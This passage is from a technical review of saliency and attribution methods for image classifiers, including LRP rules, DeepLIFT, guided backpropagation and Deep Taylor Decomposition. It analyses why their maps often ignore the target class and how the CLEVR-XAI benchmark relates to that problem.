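$$p_i = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[h]\, w_i}{w_i^\top \operatorname{cov}[h]\, w_i},$$

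where $\operatorname{cov}[h]$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. The backward pass then uses the patterns in place of the weights.

Sixt and colleagues noticed that this formula is nearly one step of power iteration, a standard algorithm for finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, and each multiplication turns the vector further towards that eigenvector. PatternNet does this once to every weight vector in a layer, with the same covariance matrix, so all the patterns turn towards the same eigenvector.

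If two inputs vary independently with variances 9 and 1, neurons with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have patterns $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, -0.1)$. These patterns are only 13° apart, although the weight vectors are perpendicular.

In VGG-16, the largest singular value of the pattern matrix was more than 6 times the second largest in almost every layer. If the leading directions of successive layers align, these ratios multiply to more than 1,000 over four layers. PatternNet was among the fastest rules to converge in the CSC test. Sixt and colleagues add that this convergence may even be desirable for PatternNet, since its purpose is to recover the signal in the data. But a user who wants an explanation of one class score gets little from a map of the signal in a photograph.

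PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern, so the layer matrix is $(W \odot P)^\top$, where the rows of $P$ are the patterns. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that products of these matrices approach rank 1, because few results exist on the singular values of entry-by-entry products.

The theorem does apply when the inputs are uncorrelated. Each entry of the pattern then has the same sign as its weight, so their product cannot be negative. The definition of the pattern also implies $w_i^\top p_i = 1$, so every neuron passes on exactly the relevance it receives. In the example above, both neurons distribute their relevance as $(0.9, 0.1)$, so the layer matrix already has rank 1 even though their weights differ in sign on the second input. Real activations are correlated, which can make some of these products negative, and then the theorem no longer applies.

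In VGG-16, the leading singular value stood out much more in PatternAttribution's $W \odot P$ than in the plain weights $W$. Sixt and colleagues also examined how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up. This alignment increased the dominance of the leading direction at some layers for PatternAttribution and reduced it for the plain weights. In the CSC test, PatternAttribution converged exponentially, but more slowly than PatternNet. The singular-value analysis used a single set of patterns, so another network or another estimate of the covariance could give a different rate.

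### DeepLIFT: letting the signs mix

DeepLIFT explains a difference. It compares the network's activations on the image with those on a reference input, such as a black or blurred picture, and distributes the change in the logit, $f_k(x) - f_k(x^0)$, among the pixels. It keeps positive relevance $r^+$ and negative relevance $r^-$ in separate vectors. For a linear layer, the rule for the positive one is

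$$r^{+}_{l} = M_{>0}^\top \odot \left( (W^{+})^\top r^{+}_{l+1} + (W^{-})^\top r^{-}_{l+1} \right).$$

$W^+$ holds the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. The mask $M_{>0}$ selects inputs whose activation is above its reference value. An analogous rule gives $r^-$. The second term is important because it makes negative relevance positive when it passes through a negative weight. If the two vectors are stacked into one, the matrix that acts on the stack contains the negative weights, so the cone argument does not apply.

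Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing preserves the rank by removing it. In their ablation, positive relevance passes only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. The theorem then predicts that both chains converge. The positive chain is a product of non-negative matrices. The matrices in the negative chain have only zero or negative entries, but the product of two such matrices is non-negative, so grouping the layers in pairs also gives a product of non-negative matrices.

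The ablated version converged about as fast as the z-plus rule, while the original did not converge. This is the most informative comparison in the study because the two versions differ only in the mixing. Numerical instability corrupted one measurement, driving the cosine of the ablated version to 0 in the first layers of ResNet-50. Without the rest of the curve, that value would suggest that the rule preserves information, so a low CSC is not reliable evidence on its own.

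The experiment shows that DeepLIFT depends on the mixing. It does not prove that mixing protects every rule or every depth. LRP-αβ with moderate weights also mixes signs. DeepLIFT's result is also less independent of LRP-z's than it seems. Nam and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT's Rescale version is equivalent to gradient times input in rectifier networks. The equivalence is exact if the reference is zero and the network has no biases, because every neuron's reference activation is then zero.

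### Relative LRP

Two newer proposals come from the same pair of researchers. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to avoid LRP-z's division by a neuron's summed contributions, which can be close to zero. Their rule simply omits the division. Apart from constant factors, a neuron receives

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} R_j .$$

The weights keep their signs, so the layer matrices are not non-negative and the theorem does not predict a loss of rank. For a single layer the result is the same as LRP-z after rescaling. In a network without skip connections, the full backward pass is

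$$R \;\propto\; x \odot W_1^\top D_1\, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^\top D_{n-1}\, W_n^\top v ,$$

where $D_l$ is a diagonal matrix of the activations in layer $l$. Gradient times input has the same form, with a 1 for every active neuron in place of its activation. Relative LRP therefore gives extra weight to paths through strongly active neurons, and does so again at every layer.

Uneven activations could also cause a loss of rank, to a degree that depends on how uneven they are. Relevance that has passed through a single neuron spreads to the pixels in the same pattern whatever the target class. If a few neurons per layer have activations many times larger than the others, most of the relevance passes through them, and maps for different classes become more alike even though the matrices have mixed signs.

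Omitting the division also weakens conservation. Nyiri and Gibaru state that the scores still sum to the output up to a factor. But without biases, a neuron passes on its relevance multiplied by its value, so the factor differs between neurons and the total depends on the image and the class.

Their experiments do not test the class sensitivity of Relative LRP. They kept a small share of the highest-scoring inputs, set the rest to zero and checked whether the network still recognised the image. On photographs of cats and dogs, keeping 15% of the inputs gave an accuracy of 0.81, against 0.62 for the best competing LRP rule. However, any map that finds the animal scores well on a photograph of one animal. In the ImageNet tests they explained only the network's highest-scoring class, and they did not compare maps for different classes or measure the alignment of random vectors.

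### Sinkhorn propagation

In November 2026 Gibaru and Nyiri introduced Sinkhorn relevance propagation, and this time they tested dependence on the class. LRP works from the top down, dividing each neuron's relevance without accounting for what lies further below. Sinkhorn propagation instead chooses the whole flow of relevance at once. Among all flows that conserve relevance, it takes the one closest, in relative entropy, to the contributions of the forward pass.

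Suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, and these contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP splits the output according to the last layer's contributions, sending 4 through the first neuron and 1 through the second. Sinkhorn propagation balances both layers and sends 10/3 through the first and 5/3 through the second.

For non-negative contributions the solution has the form

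$$\pi_{ij} = z_{ij}^+ \,\frac{\varphi_j}{\varphi_i},$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the relevance that flows from neuron $j$ down to neuron $i$, and $z_{ij}^+$ is the positive contribution of $i$ to $j$. The algorithm finds the positive numbers $\varphi$, one per neuron, by repeated sweeps through the network. This default version uses positive contributions only, so its layer matrices are non-negative, and their columns sum to 1 as under the z-plus rule.

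The theorem applies to two vectors multiplied by the same matrices. But the numbers $\varphi$ depend on the chosen output, so "cat" and "dog" get different matrices, and their maps could in principle differ even if each product had rank 1.

Gibaru and Nyiri checked this on VGG-16 with 50 photographs by computing the unsigned rank correlation between the maps for the predicted class and the second-ranked class. They also measured faithfulness on 200 photographs by blurring patches from most to least relevant and from least to most relevant, then comparing the effects on the prediction. Higher scores are better, and a random map scores about zero.

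| Rule | Negative share of relevance | Correlation between classes | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-z | 50% | 0.76 | 0.053 |
| z-plus | 0% | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| LRP-αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 20% | 1.00 | 0.431 |
| Sinkhorn, default | 0% | 1.00 | 0.329 |
| Sinkhorn, signed | 2% | 1.00 | 0.427 |

The signed version of Sinkhorn propagation includes negative contributions as counter-evidence. It takes 93 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for the z-plus rule, and its maps are no more class-dependent than those of the other methods. With LRP-αβ, a fifth of the relevance is negative, but the pixels are still ranked in the same order for both classes, which agrees with the CSC measurements.

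The top two classes for a photograph are often closely related, which would justify some of the similarity between their maps, but the correlation for LRP-z was 0.76 on the same pairs of classes. Even that figure is probably too high, because LRP-z multiplies both maps by the same pixel values.

The lower layers lose the class information under the z-plus rule and LRP-αβ but preserve it under LRP-z. This loss helps explain the correlations of 1.00 for the first two rules. Gibaru and Nyiri attribute these correlations to the class entering the rules only through the output layer, but that cannot be the whole explanation because the same is true of LRP-z.

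LRP-z was the only rule in the comparison whose maps clearly changed with the class, but switching to it has a drawback, because its maps were barely more faithful than a random map (last column of the table). Its scores alternate in sign from pixel to pixel and largely cancel within a patch, and 92% of the logit goes to the biases instead of the pixels. The faithfulness test uses only the map for the predicted class, so producing the same map for every other class does not lower a rule's result.

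## Why guided backpropagation reproduces the input image

The rank-1 theorem does not explain why Selvaraju and colleagues could not tell apart the guided backpropagation maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat". The theorem concerns vectors multiplied by the same matrices, but guided backpropagation also sets negative backward signals to zero. Which signals are negative depends on the target class, so the signals for "boxer" and "tiger cat" in effect pass through different matrices. Sixt and colleagues describe the result as a different failure from the loss of rank.

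### What each rule removes at a rectifier

Let $a_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$ and $r_j$ the backward signal that reaches it from above. The gradient passes $r_j$ on if the neuron was active. Three other rules change this condition and otherwise propagate the signal like the gradient:

- Deconvnet passes $r_j$ on if $r_j > 0$, whether or not the neuron was active.
- Guided backpropagation requires both $a_j > 0$ and $r_j > 0$.
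- RectGrad requires the product $a_j r_j$ to exceed a threshold $\tau$.

For a layer of four neurons and $\tau = 4$, the rules pass on these signals:

| Activation | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation | RectGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The signal of −4 belongs to an active neuron that lowers the logit, and only the gradient keeps it. Sundararajan and colleagues show the consequence with the network $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1 and the gradient is $(1, -1)$. Guided backpropagation and Deconvnet both give $(1, 0)$, even though raising $x_2$ lowers the output.

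The two older rules were not designed to explain a choice between classes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, built Deconvnet to show which pattern in an image had activated a given neuron. Because activations in a rectifier network are never negative, Zeiler and Fergus also rectified the reconstructed signal. They noted that the result resembles a small piece of the original image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation, a variant that works on a wider range of networks, including their own, which had no max-pooling layers.

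RectGrad is a later attempt to remove the noise from gradient maps. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) attributes the noise to irrelevant features that get through the rectifiers. RectGrad sets the threshold $\tau$ in each layer as a percentile of the products $a_j r_j$, and the paper uses the 98th percentile for most comparisons. The final scores are multiplied by the input, and negative ones are dropped. With $\tau = 0$, this is guided backpropagation times input, with negative scores dropped.

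### How positive signals add up to the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input in a network that has learned nothing. Their network has one convolutional layer, a rectifier and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. For one image patch $y$ and $N$ filters $w_i$, the guided signal for class $k$ is

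$$s_k(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} [V_{ik}]^+ \; \mathbf{1}[w_i^\top y > 0] \; w_i ,$$

where $V_{ik}$ is the weight from filter $i$ at this location to logit $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for active filters and 0 for the rest. All weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, and $N$ is large. The argument has three steps.

1. A filter is active only if it points within 90° of the patch. Across many active filters, the components perpendicular to the patch cancel, but the components along it are all positive. Counting inactive filters as zero, the average is $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$.
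2. The rectified weights $[V_{ik}]^+$ are independent of the filters and have the positive mean $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ for every class. The sum is therefore close to $N \frac{c^2}{2\pi} \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$, whatever $k$ is.
3. Adding the recovered patches back at their locations gives a multiple of the image, if all patches have the same length and one ignores the border.

Step 1 divides each patch by its own length, and real patches differ in length, so the recovered picture is the input with its faint areas amplified.

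Without the backward rectification, step 2 fails because the weights $V_{ik}$ average to zero. The image term then disappears, and the gradient is close to random noise.

A small example shows how little the choice of class can change the map. The input is a patch of two numbers, and there are eight filters of equal length at 45° intervals. Measured from the patch's direction, the four active filters point at −67.5°, −22.5°, 22.5° and 67.5°. Suppose their backward signals are 1, −2, 1 and −1 for "cat" and the opposite for "dog", so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Guided backpropagation uses only the filters with positive signals, which are those at −67.5° and 22.5° for "cat" and the other two for "dog". The two maps have no filter in common, yet they point to −22.5° and about 4°, only 27° apart, with the patch's direction between them.

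How many filters count as "many" depends on the filter size. From the averages in the proof, the typical angle $\theta$ between a patch of $p$ numbers and its recovered version satisfies roughly

$$\tan^2\theta \approx \frac{\pi^2 (p-1)}{N} .$$

A 3×3 colour filter has $p = 27$, so 256 filters give an angle of 45°, and overlapping patches average out some of the remaining error. If every hidden neuron is connected to all of a 224×224 colour image, $p$ is about 150,000, and 4,096 neurons give an angle of 87°, so the result is practically noise. Consistent with this, Nie and colleagues got a recognisable cat from guided backpropagation in a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but noise in a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and a smaller image, the fully connected network did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters.

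Deconvnet fails at step 1 because it includes the inactive filters, which cancel the active ones. A max-pooling layer, however, keeps only the largest activation in each small window, and the backward pass returns the signal only to the neuron that produced it. That neuron was almost certainly active, so pooling largely substitutes for the missing forward condition. When Nie and colleagues added a pooling layer to the random network, Deconvnet also produced a recognisable cat. The substitution is imperfect, which may explain the odd textures in Deconvnet maps.

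### From random weights to trained ones

Nie and colleagues extend the proof to deeper random networks by arguing that the signals reaching the first layer are again approximately independent Gaussians with mean zero. In a random VGG-16, guided backpropagation and Deconvnet both recovered the fine detail of the photograph.

Training breaks the assumptions because trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges. A patch without such a pattern activates few neurons and is missing from the map. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. The convolutional layers determine which patches remain, regardless of the target class.

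Their argument for this last point is the weakest part of the analysis. They compare the weights into two neurons of VGG-16's first fully connected layer, find nearly identical histograms, and infer that the two neurons have nearly identical maps. But two independent random vectors can also have nearly identical histograms while being almost perpendicular. The conclusion depends on the recovery effect in the layers below, which the proof establishes only for random weights.

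The experiments are better evidence. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, Nie and colleagues measured the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen logits. The gradient maps were much further apart than the guided backpropagation or Deconvnet maps, both in a VGG-16 with random weights and in a trained one. In another test, they kept VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and randomised the rest. The background faded from the guided backpropagation map as they kept more trained convolutional layers, but keeping the trained fully connected layers as well made almost no difference.

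They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided map hardly changed. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of test to argue that RectGrad is class-sensitive, since its maps often changed. They add that the recovery proof does not apply to RectGrad, because the product $a_j r_j$ is not Gaussian and the threshold varies between layers.

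Neither argument is convincing. A method can fall outside the assumptions of a proof and still behave as the proof predicts. Altering a photograph also changes activations throughout the network, so the map may change because of those activations and not because of the new class. Kim and colleagues also report that RectGrad maps resemble guided backpropagation times input for thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentile, because most activations are zero, so $\tau$ is close to zero. Sixt and colleagues used the recommended 98th percentile and still found the maps insensitive to the later layers.

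### The negative filtering rule

The guided maps and z-plus maps of a trained network look much alike, which suggests a common cause. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes one, and defines the input alignment of a map as its cosine similarity to the image.

A negative filtering rule is the gradient's rule with a filter $F_l$ that sets some entries of the layer matrix to zero. Whenever the filter changes anything, it must increase the inner product of the backward signal with the activations below:

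$$\langle h_{l-1},\, F_l(W_l^\top M_l)\, r_l \rangle \;>\; \langle h_{l-1},\, W_l^\top M_l\, r_l \rangle .$$

Without biases, the right-hand side is the sum of the products $a_j r_j$ over the neurons of layer $l$. For the four neurons in the table, this sum is $6 + 1 - 8 + 0 = -1$. Guided backpropagation removes the −8, which raises the sum to 7. The z-plus rule also raises the sum, but it removes negative weights instead of negative signals. Deep Taylor Decomposition uses this rule in all layers above the input.

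Zheng and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, every negative filtering rule gives approximately the input image. The distribution of the weights must be isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction, but it need not be Gaussian. The geometry is the same as in the eight-filter example.

The proof does not apply directly to deeper networks, because filtering in the upper layers makes the backward signal depend on the activations. But if the filters are orthogonal and of equal length, a backward signal proportional to the activations gives a map at least as well aligned with the input as random signals do. This is because weighting each active filter by its activation gives the projection of the input onto those filters, which is the closest approximation they can produce. Alignment in one layer therefore improves alignment in the layer below.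 Zheng and colleagues confirmed the trend in VGG-16 by replacing the gradient's rule with a modified rule, one layer at a time from the top. The alignment of the final map rose as they replaced the rule in more layers, and it was higher with random weights than with trained ones.

The unification is looser than it appears:

- RectGrad with a positive threshold also removes positive products. In the table it gives 6, above the gradient's −1. Without the third neuron, the gradient would give 7 and RectGrad still 6, which violates the definition.
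- The z-plus rule divides each neuron's relevance by that neuron's own positive contributions. Zheng and colleagues treat this as an overall scale that vanishes on display, but the factor differs between neurons.
- The two theorems make conflicting demands. Recovery needs many more filters than a patch has numbers, yet at most 27 filters of size 3×3×3 can be orthogonal, and VGG-16's first layer has 64.

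So the common mechanism is plausible, and the layer-by-layer measurements support it, but the theorems do not establish it for the networks in use.

### Where the predictions differ from loss of rank

The two accounts differ most clearly on guided backpropagation and RectGrad, because the rank-1 theorem does not cover them. For the z-plus rule, where both accounts apply, Zheng and colleagues looked for a change to the upper layers that would alter the map. According to them, the rank-1 account predicts that no such change exists, while theirs predicts that a change will alter the map if it destroys the alignment.

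One experiment compared randomising weights with removing them. Removal left connections from only 0.25% of the inputs in the linear layers, and only the first row and column of each kernel in the convolutional layers. Much of the input image disappeared from the attribution maps after removal, but not after randomisation.

This is evidence against the claim that upper layers never matter, but weaker evidence against the theorem. VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs, so keeping 0.25% of them leaves about 63 neurons through which relevance can enter the convolutional layers. Even where the mix of channels has converged, the amount of relevance at each location can depend on where relevance enters. Thinned-out kernels also overlap less, which slows convergence between locations.

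In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or from only the smallest 10% that were not zero. The maps differed when the starting layer was near the input, but the difference vanished for higher layers. They present this as evidence that large activations are not the reason the maps are insensitive. Loss of rank predicts the same result for the z-plus rule.

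They also tested a prediction against the work of Nie and colleagues. When they drew VGG-16's weights evenly from a ring, which is isotropic but not Gaussian, the maps aligned with the input about as well as with Gaussian weights. Alignment was significantly worse and the colours were distorted when they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is not isotropic. This supports the wider theorem, though it concerns only untrained networks.

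### Information without a question

Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses in its decision, and that reading them as a score for each pixel is a mistake. On this view, a negative value is part of the same recovered picture rather than evidence against the class.

To test whether that information is sufficient, they rescaled guided maps to the range of the original images and fed them back into a ResNet-18 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92.47% accuracy. They then compared the evidence for the class in the last layer with the evidence from the original image. In one group of results the evidence stayed similar, and in the other it changed considerably. Errors were more common in the second group. The maps therefore contain something relevant to the decision. But a clean drawing of the object might also pass this test, even though the drawing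 would be the same for every class.

"Used" also has a weak meaning here, since it requires only that part of the image activates neurons. A random network uses the whole photograph in this sense, and the map shows nearly all of it. In a trained network, the map omits what the filters don't respond to, so a developer can see from it that the background was lost before the higher layers. If the image contains a cat and a dog, both appear in the map because both activate neurons.

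Zheng and colleagues examined a network that classified a picture of a loupe, a small magnifying glass, as a tub. They traced the maps through successive layers, saw colour and background fade until a drain and a human figure stood out, and concluded that the drain had misled the network. To make these maps, they started from the activations of an intermediate layer instead of a signal from a logit. No target class enters that computation, so the maps would be the same for "loupe" as for "tub", and the viewer has to supply the link between the drain and the tub.

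## Whether Deep Taylor Decomposition justifies the rules

Unlike guided backpropagation, the z-plus rule comes with a theory of why its scores should count as an explanation. Montavon and colleagues derived the rule from Deep Taylor Decomposition, and later work often cites the derivation as a reason to trust the rule's maps. If the derivation holds for deep networks, one could defend near-identical maps for "cat" and "dog" as the correct result of a principled definition of relevance.

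### From a Taylor expansion to the z-plus rule

The starting point is a function $f$ whose value measures how much of some object an image $x$ contains. Montavon and colleagues look for a root point $\tilde{x}$, a similar image for which $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$. For a street scene and the class "building", this could be the same scene with the building blurred. The first-order Taylor expansion around the root is

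$$f(x) = \sum_p \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \varepsilon .$$

Each term in the sum is the relevance of one pixel, calculated by multiplying the pixel's difference from its value at the root by the function's sensitivity to that pixel. The remainder $\varepsilon$ contains the higher-order terms, which the method leaves out.

Searching for a root of a whole network is slow and may fail. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore treats the relevance of each neuron as a function of the activations one layer below, and expands that smaller function around one of its roots. The terms of this expansion become the relevance of the lower neurons, and the procedure repeats down to the pixels.

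Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its rectified neurons. The relevance of each neuron is then its own activation,

$$R_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big), \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad b_j \le 0 .$$

To find a root for an active neuron, start at the activations $a$ and move along $a - t v$ for some direction $v$. The neuron's value falls by $t \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$, so it reaches zero at $t = R_j / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$. The derivative with respect to $a_i$ is $w_{ij}$, and multiplying it by the distance moved, $t v_i$, gives the share of input $i$:

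$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j .$$

For the z-plus rule, $v_i$ equals $a_i$ where the weight is positive and zero elsewhere, so the search shrinks only the inputs with positive weights. It always finds a root, because once those inputs reach zero, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias remain. It also never makes an activation negative, so a preceding rectifier could produce the root. A 2016 summary, *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, states that the rule applies to any ReLU neuron with positive inputs and negative bias.

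Other directions produce other rules. Take a neuron with activations 3 and 1, weights 1 and −1 and no bias, so its value is 2:

| How the search reaches zero | Root | Relevance | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs in proportion | (0, 0) | (3, −1) | LRP-z |
| Shrink only the supporting input | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | z-plus |
| Take the shortest path | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | $w^2$ rule |
| Raise only the inhibiting input | (3, 3) | (0, 2) | – |

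Every row adds up to 2, and every root has non-negative activations. Montavon and colleagues choose the rule by the range of inputs a layer can receive. They use the $w^2$ rule, which shares relevance in proportion to squared weights, for unrestricted inputs, and the z-plus rule for non-negative ones. This criterion cannot be used to choose among the four roots here, because all of them are in the permitted range.

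### The step to deep networks

In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance no longer equals its activation, because it also depends on the layers above. Montavon and colleagues write the relevance as the activation times a positive factor. They argue that this factor depends only weakly on the activations, so they treat it as constant. Each layer then has the same form as the one-layer network, and the z-plus rule applies again.

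The approximation can be poor. In the table, the z-plus rule gives the first input a relevance of 2, which is its activation, 3, multiplied by a factor of 2/3. If the second input's activation rises from 1 to 2, the neuron's value falls to 1 and the factor falls to 1/3. Treating the factor as constant ignores this effect of the inhibiting input.

Montavon and colleagues also propose training a small model to predict the relevance of each neuron, but large networks have too many neurons for this. For the image classifiers CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, they used the constant factor instead. These networks have positive biases, which the theory forbids, so they treated such biases as extra neurons that absorb relevance. The maps for the two networks were very similar, which Montavon and colleagues take as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture. But loss of rank could also explain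 the similarity, because two networks that respond to the same edges will get similar maps even if they reach their decisions differently.

### Roots outside the linear region

In 2022 Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf, two of the three researchers who proved the rank-1 theorem, examined the theory of Deep Taylor Decomposition. Sixt (2024) concludes in a doctoral thesis that the method either is under-constrained or reduces to gradient times input.

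The analysis relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. A linear region is a set of inputs for which the same neurons are active, so the gradient is constant within it. A first-order expansion is exact within the region but can be wrong outside it. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, where the output is 2. The origin is a root because $f(0) = 0$, but the gradient there is zero, so expanding around it assigns no relevance. Expanding around $x = 1$, at the edge of the active region, assigns a relevance of 2, the full output.

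Montavon and colleagues require non-positive biases to guarantee a root at the origin, but this example shows that such a root may be useless. The one-layer derivation still holds because its root search stops where the neuron switches off. In a deep network, however, Sixt and Landgraf prove that a valid root must lie in a region where all the layers from the root's layer to the output are linear. The propagation rules determine their roots from a single layer's weights, and nothing ensures that those roots lie in this region. The proof also shows that splitting the problem into layers, which was meant to make good roots easier to find, cannot enlarge the region where they can lie.

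One test of how often the rules fail used a network of three layers with ten neurons each, random weights and non-positive biases. It compared the gradient at each of 1,000 random inputs with the gradient at the corresponding roots. Equal gradients are necessary, but not sufficient, for two points to share a region. Under the γ rule with γ = 1, which doubles every positive weight before distributing relevance, only 38.7% of the roots passed, so at least 61.3% were outside the valid region. For 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was the same as for the original input, so moving to the root removed none of the score to be explained. LRP-z, the $w^2$ rule and the z-plus rule also produced some invalid roots.

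One small untrained network is enough to refute the claim that these rules choose valid roots, but the percentages are weak evidence about trained classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth.

### Fixed roots and moving roots

Suppose that someone does find roots in the right region. The outcome then depends on whether the roots move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed, Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole recursion collapses to

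$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

plus whatever relevance remains at the root $\tilde{x}$ chosen for the input. This is gradient times input, measured from $\tilde{x}$ instead of from zero. The roots in the intermediate layers have no effect.

If the roots depend on the input, their derivatives enter the calculation one layer down, and choosing these derivatives can produce practically any map. The neuron from the table shows both cases. Let two pixels with values 3 and 1 pass unchanged through rectifiers to become the activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) = 2$. The root $(1, 1)$ for the output neuron gives the hidden neurons relevance 2 and 0.

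- **The root stays at (1, 1).** The hidden relevances are $h_1 - 1$ and $1 - h_2$, with derivatives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. Expanding both around a black image, $(0, 0)$, gives the pixels 3 and −1, which is gradient times input. Expanding around $(3, 0)$ gives 0 and −1. The second pixel gets a negative score, as it should, because turning it on lowers the output from 3 to 2.
- **The root moves as $(s, s)$ with $s = 3 - 2h_2$.** On this image $s = 1$, so the root and the hidden relevances are the same as before. As functions, however, the relevances are now $h_1 + 2h_2 - 3$ and $3 - 3h_2$. The second is already zero at this image and contributes nothing. The first has derivatives 1 and 2 and is zero at $(3, 0)$, so expanding around that point gives the pixels 0 and 2.

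The moving root assigns all the credit to the pixel that lowers the output. The resulting map is positive, its scores add up to the output, and every root is in the linear region or on its edge. Expanding around other zeros of the same function, such as $(2, 0.5)$ or $(1, 1)$, gives the maps $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 0)$ respectively. The formal requirements of Deep Taylor Decomposition do not favour any of these maps.

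A smooth activation function would remove the boundaries between regions and therefore the restriction on roots. But each layer of the recursion would then raise the order of the derivatives, up to order $n$ for $n$ layers, and Sixt and Landgraf consider it unclear how such chains of derivatives behave.

The failed derivation invalidates the argument that z-plus scores measure contributions to the output of a deep network, but it does not make the z-plus maps wrong. The rule is still a definite procedure, and its interpretation as a random walk does not involve a Taylor expansion. The failed derivation also does not explain why maps for different classes coincide. The same theory yields LRP-z and the z-plus rule from different roots, but only the z-plus rule loses information about the class, for the reason Sixt and colleagues had given two years earlier.

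The theory is therefore little help in choosing a rule. LRP's developers later recommended different rules for different layers, and advised users to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. One such mixture uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers and the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers. Its maps change with the class, but the evidence for this comes from experiments rather than the theory. Sixt and Landgraf add that the mixture is still insensitive to the later convolutional layers, because the signal from the layers above can only strengthen or weaken a fixed pattern at each location.

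### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

Without a derivation, tests have to justify the maps. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, objected that most existing tests alter either the image or the network, and so do not evaluate the explanation of the original prediction. They built a benchmark that alters neither.

CLEVR-XAI consists of 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects placed at random on a uniform grey surface. The objects vary in shape, size, colour and material. A network receives a scene and a question about it, and chooses one of 28 answers. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about the attributes of a single object, and 100,000 complex ones that may involve comparing or counting objects. Because a program generated both the scenes and the questions, the pixels belonging to the relevant objects are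 known. Arras and colleagues score an attribution map by the share of its relevance that falls on those pixels, and by the share of its top-ranked pixels that lie on those objects.

They compared ten methods on a Relation Network, an architecture designed for questions about how objects relate. The z-plus rule did well, and they reported "a high connection between the relevance heatmaps and the target objects". They suggested that the loss of rank might become dominant only in networks with very many layers. This suggestion is hard to reconcile with the earlier measurement on a six-layer network, where random relevance vectors already aligned almost perfectly.

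Arras and colleagues also question whether ordinary image classifiers are a fair test. They argue that such a classifier detects all the important features in an image regardless of class, and that only the final linear layer weights them for each class. Similar maps for different classes are then unsurprising, and the demand for class-specific maps may be overstated unless the network was trained to recognise several objects at once. This is a reasonable account of the activations, but a map of the "cat" logit should include the final layer's weighting. LRP-z uses the same activations, and its maps do differ between classes.

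Sixt and Landgraf reproduced the setup with a Relation Network that answered 93.47% of questions correctly, against 93.3% for the network of Arras and colleagues. They computed 1,000 z-plus maps for the correct answer and compared each with a map for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and with a map for a different question about the same scene. Changing the question visibly moved the relevance to other objects, but changing the answer made no visible difference. After they scaled the maps to run from 0 to 1, most pixels differed little in either comparison, but differences close to 1 were about ten times as common when the question changed.

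The architecture explains how a map can change with the question but not with the answer being explained. The convolutional layers reduce the scene to an 8×8 grid. The network forms all 4,096 pairs of grid locations, attaches a representation of the question to each pair, processes every pair in the same way and adds up the results. Pairs that match the question produce stronger activations, and the z-plus rule assigns more relevance to stronger activations. Suppose two objects contribute 9 and 1 to the sum under one question, and 1 and 9 under another. The rule gives the first object 90% of the relevance under the first question and 10% under the second, whichever answer the user asks about.

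The benchmark varies the question but never requires a map for another answer to the same question, so a method can score well even if its maps do not depend on the starting vector $v$.

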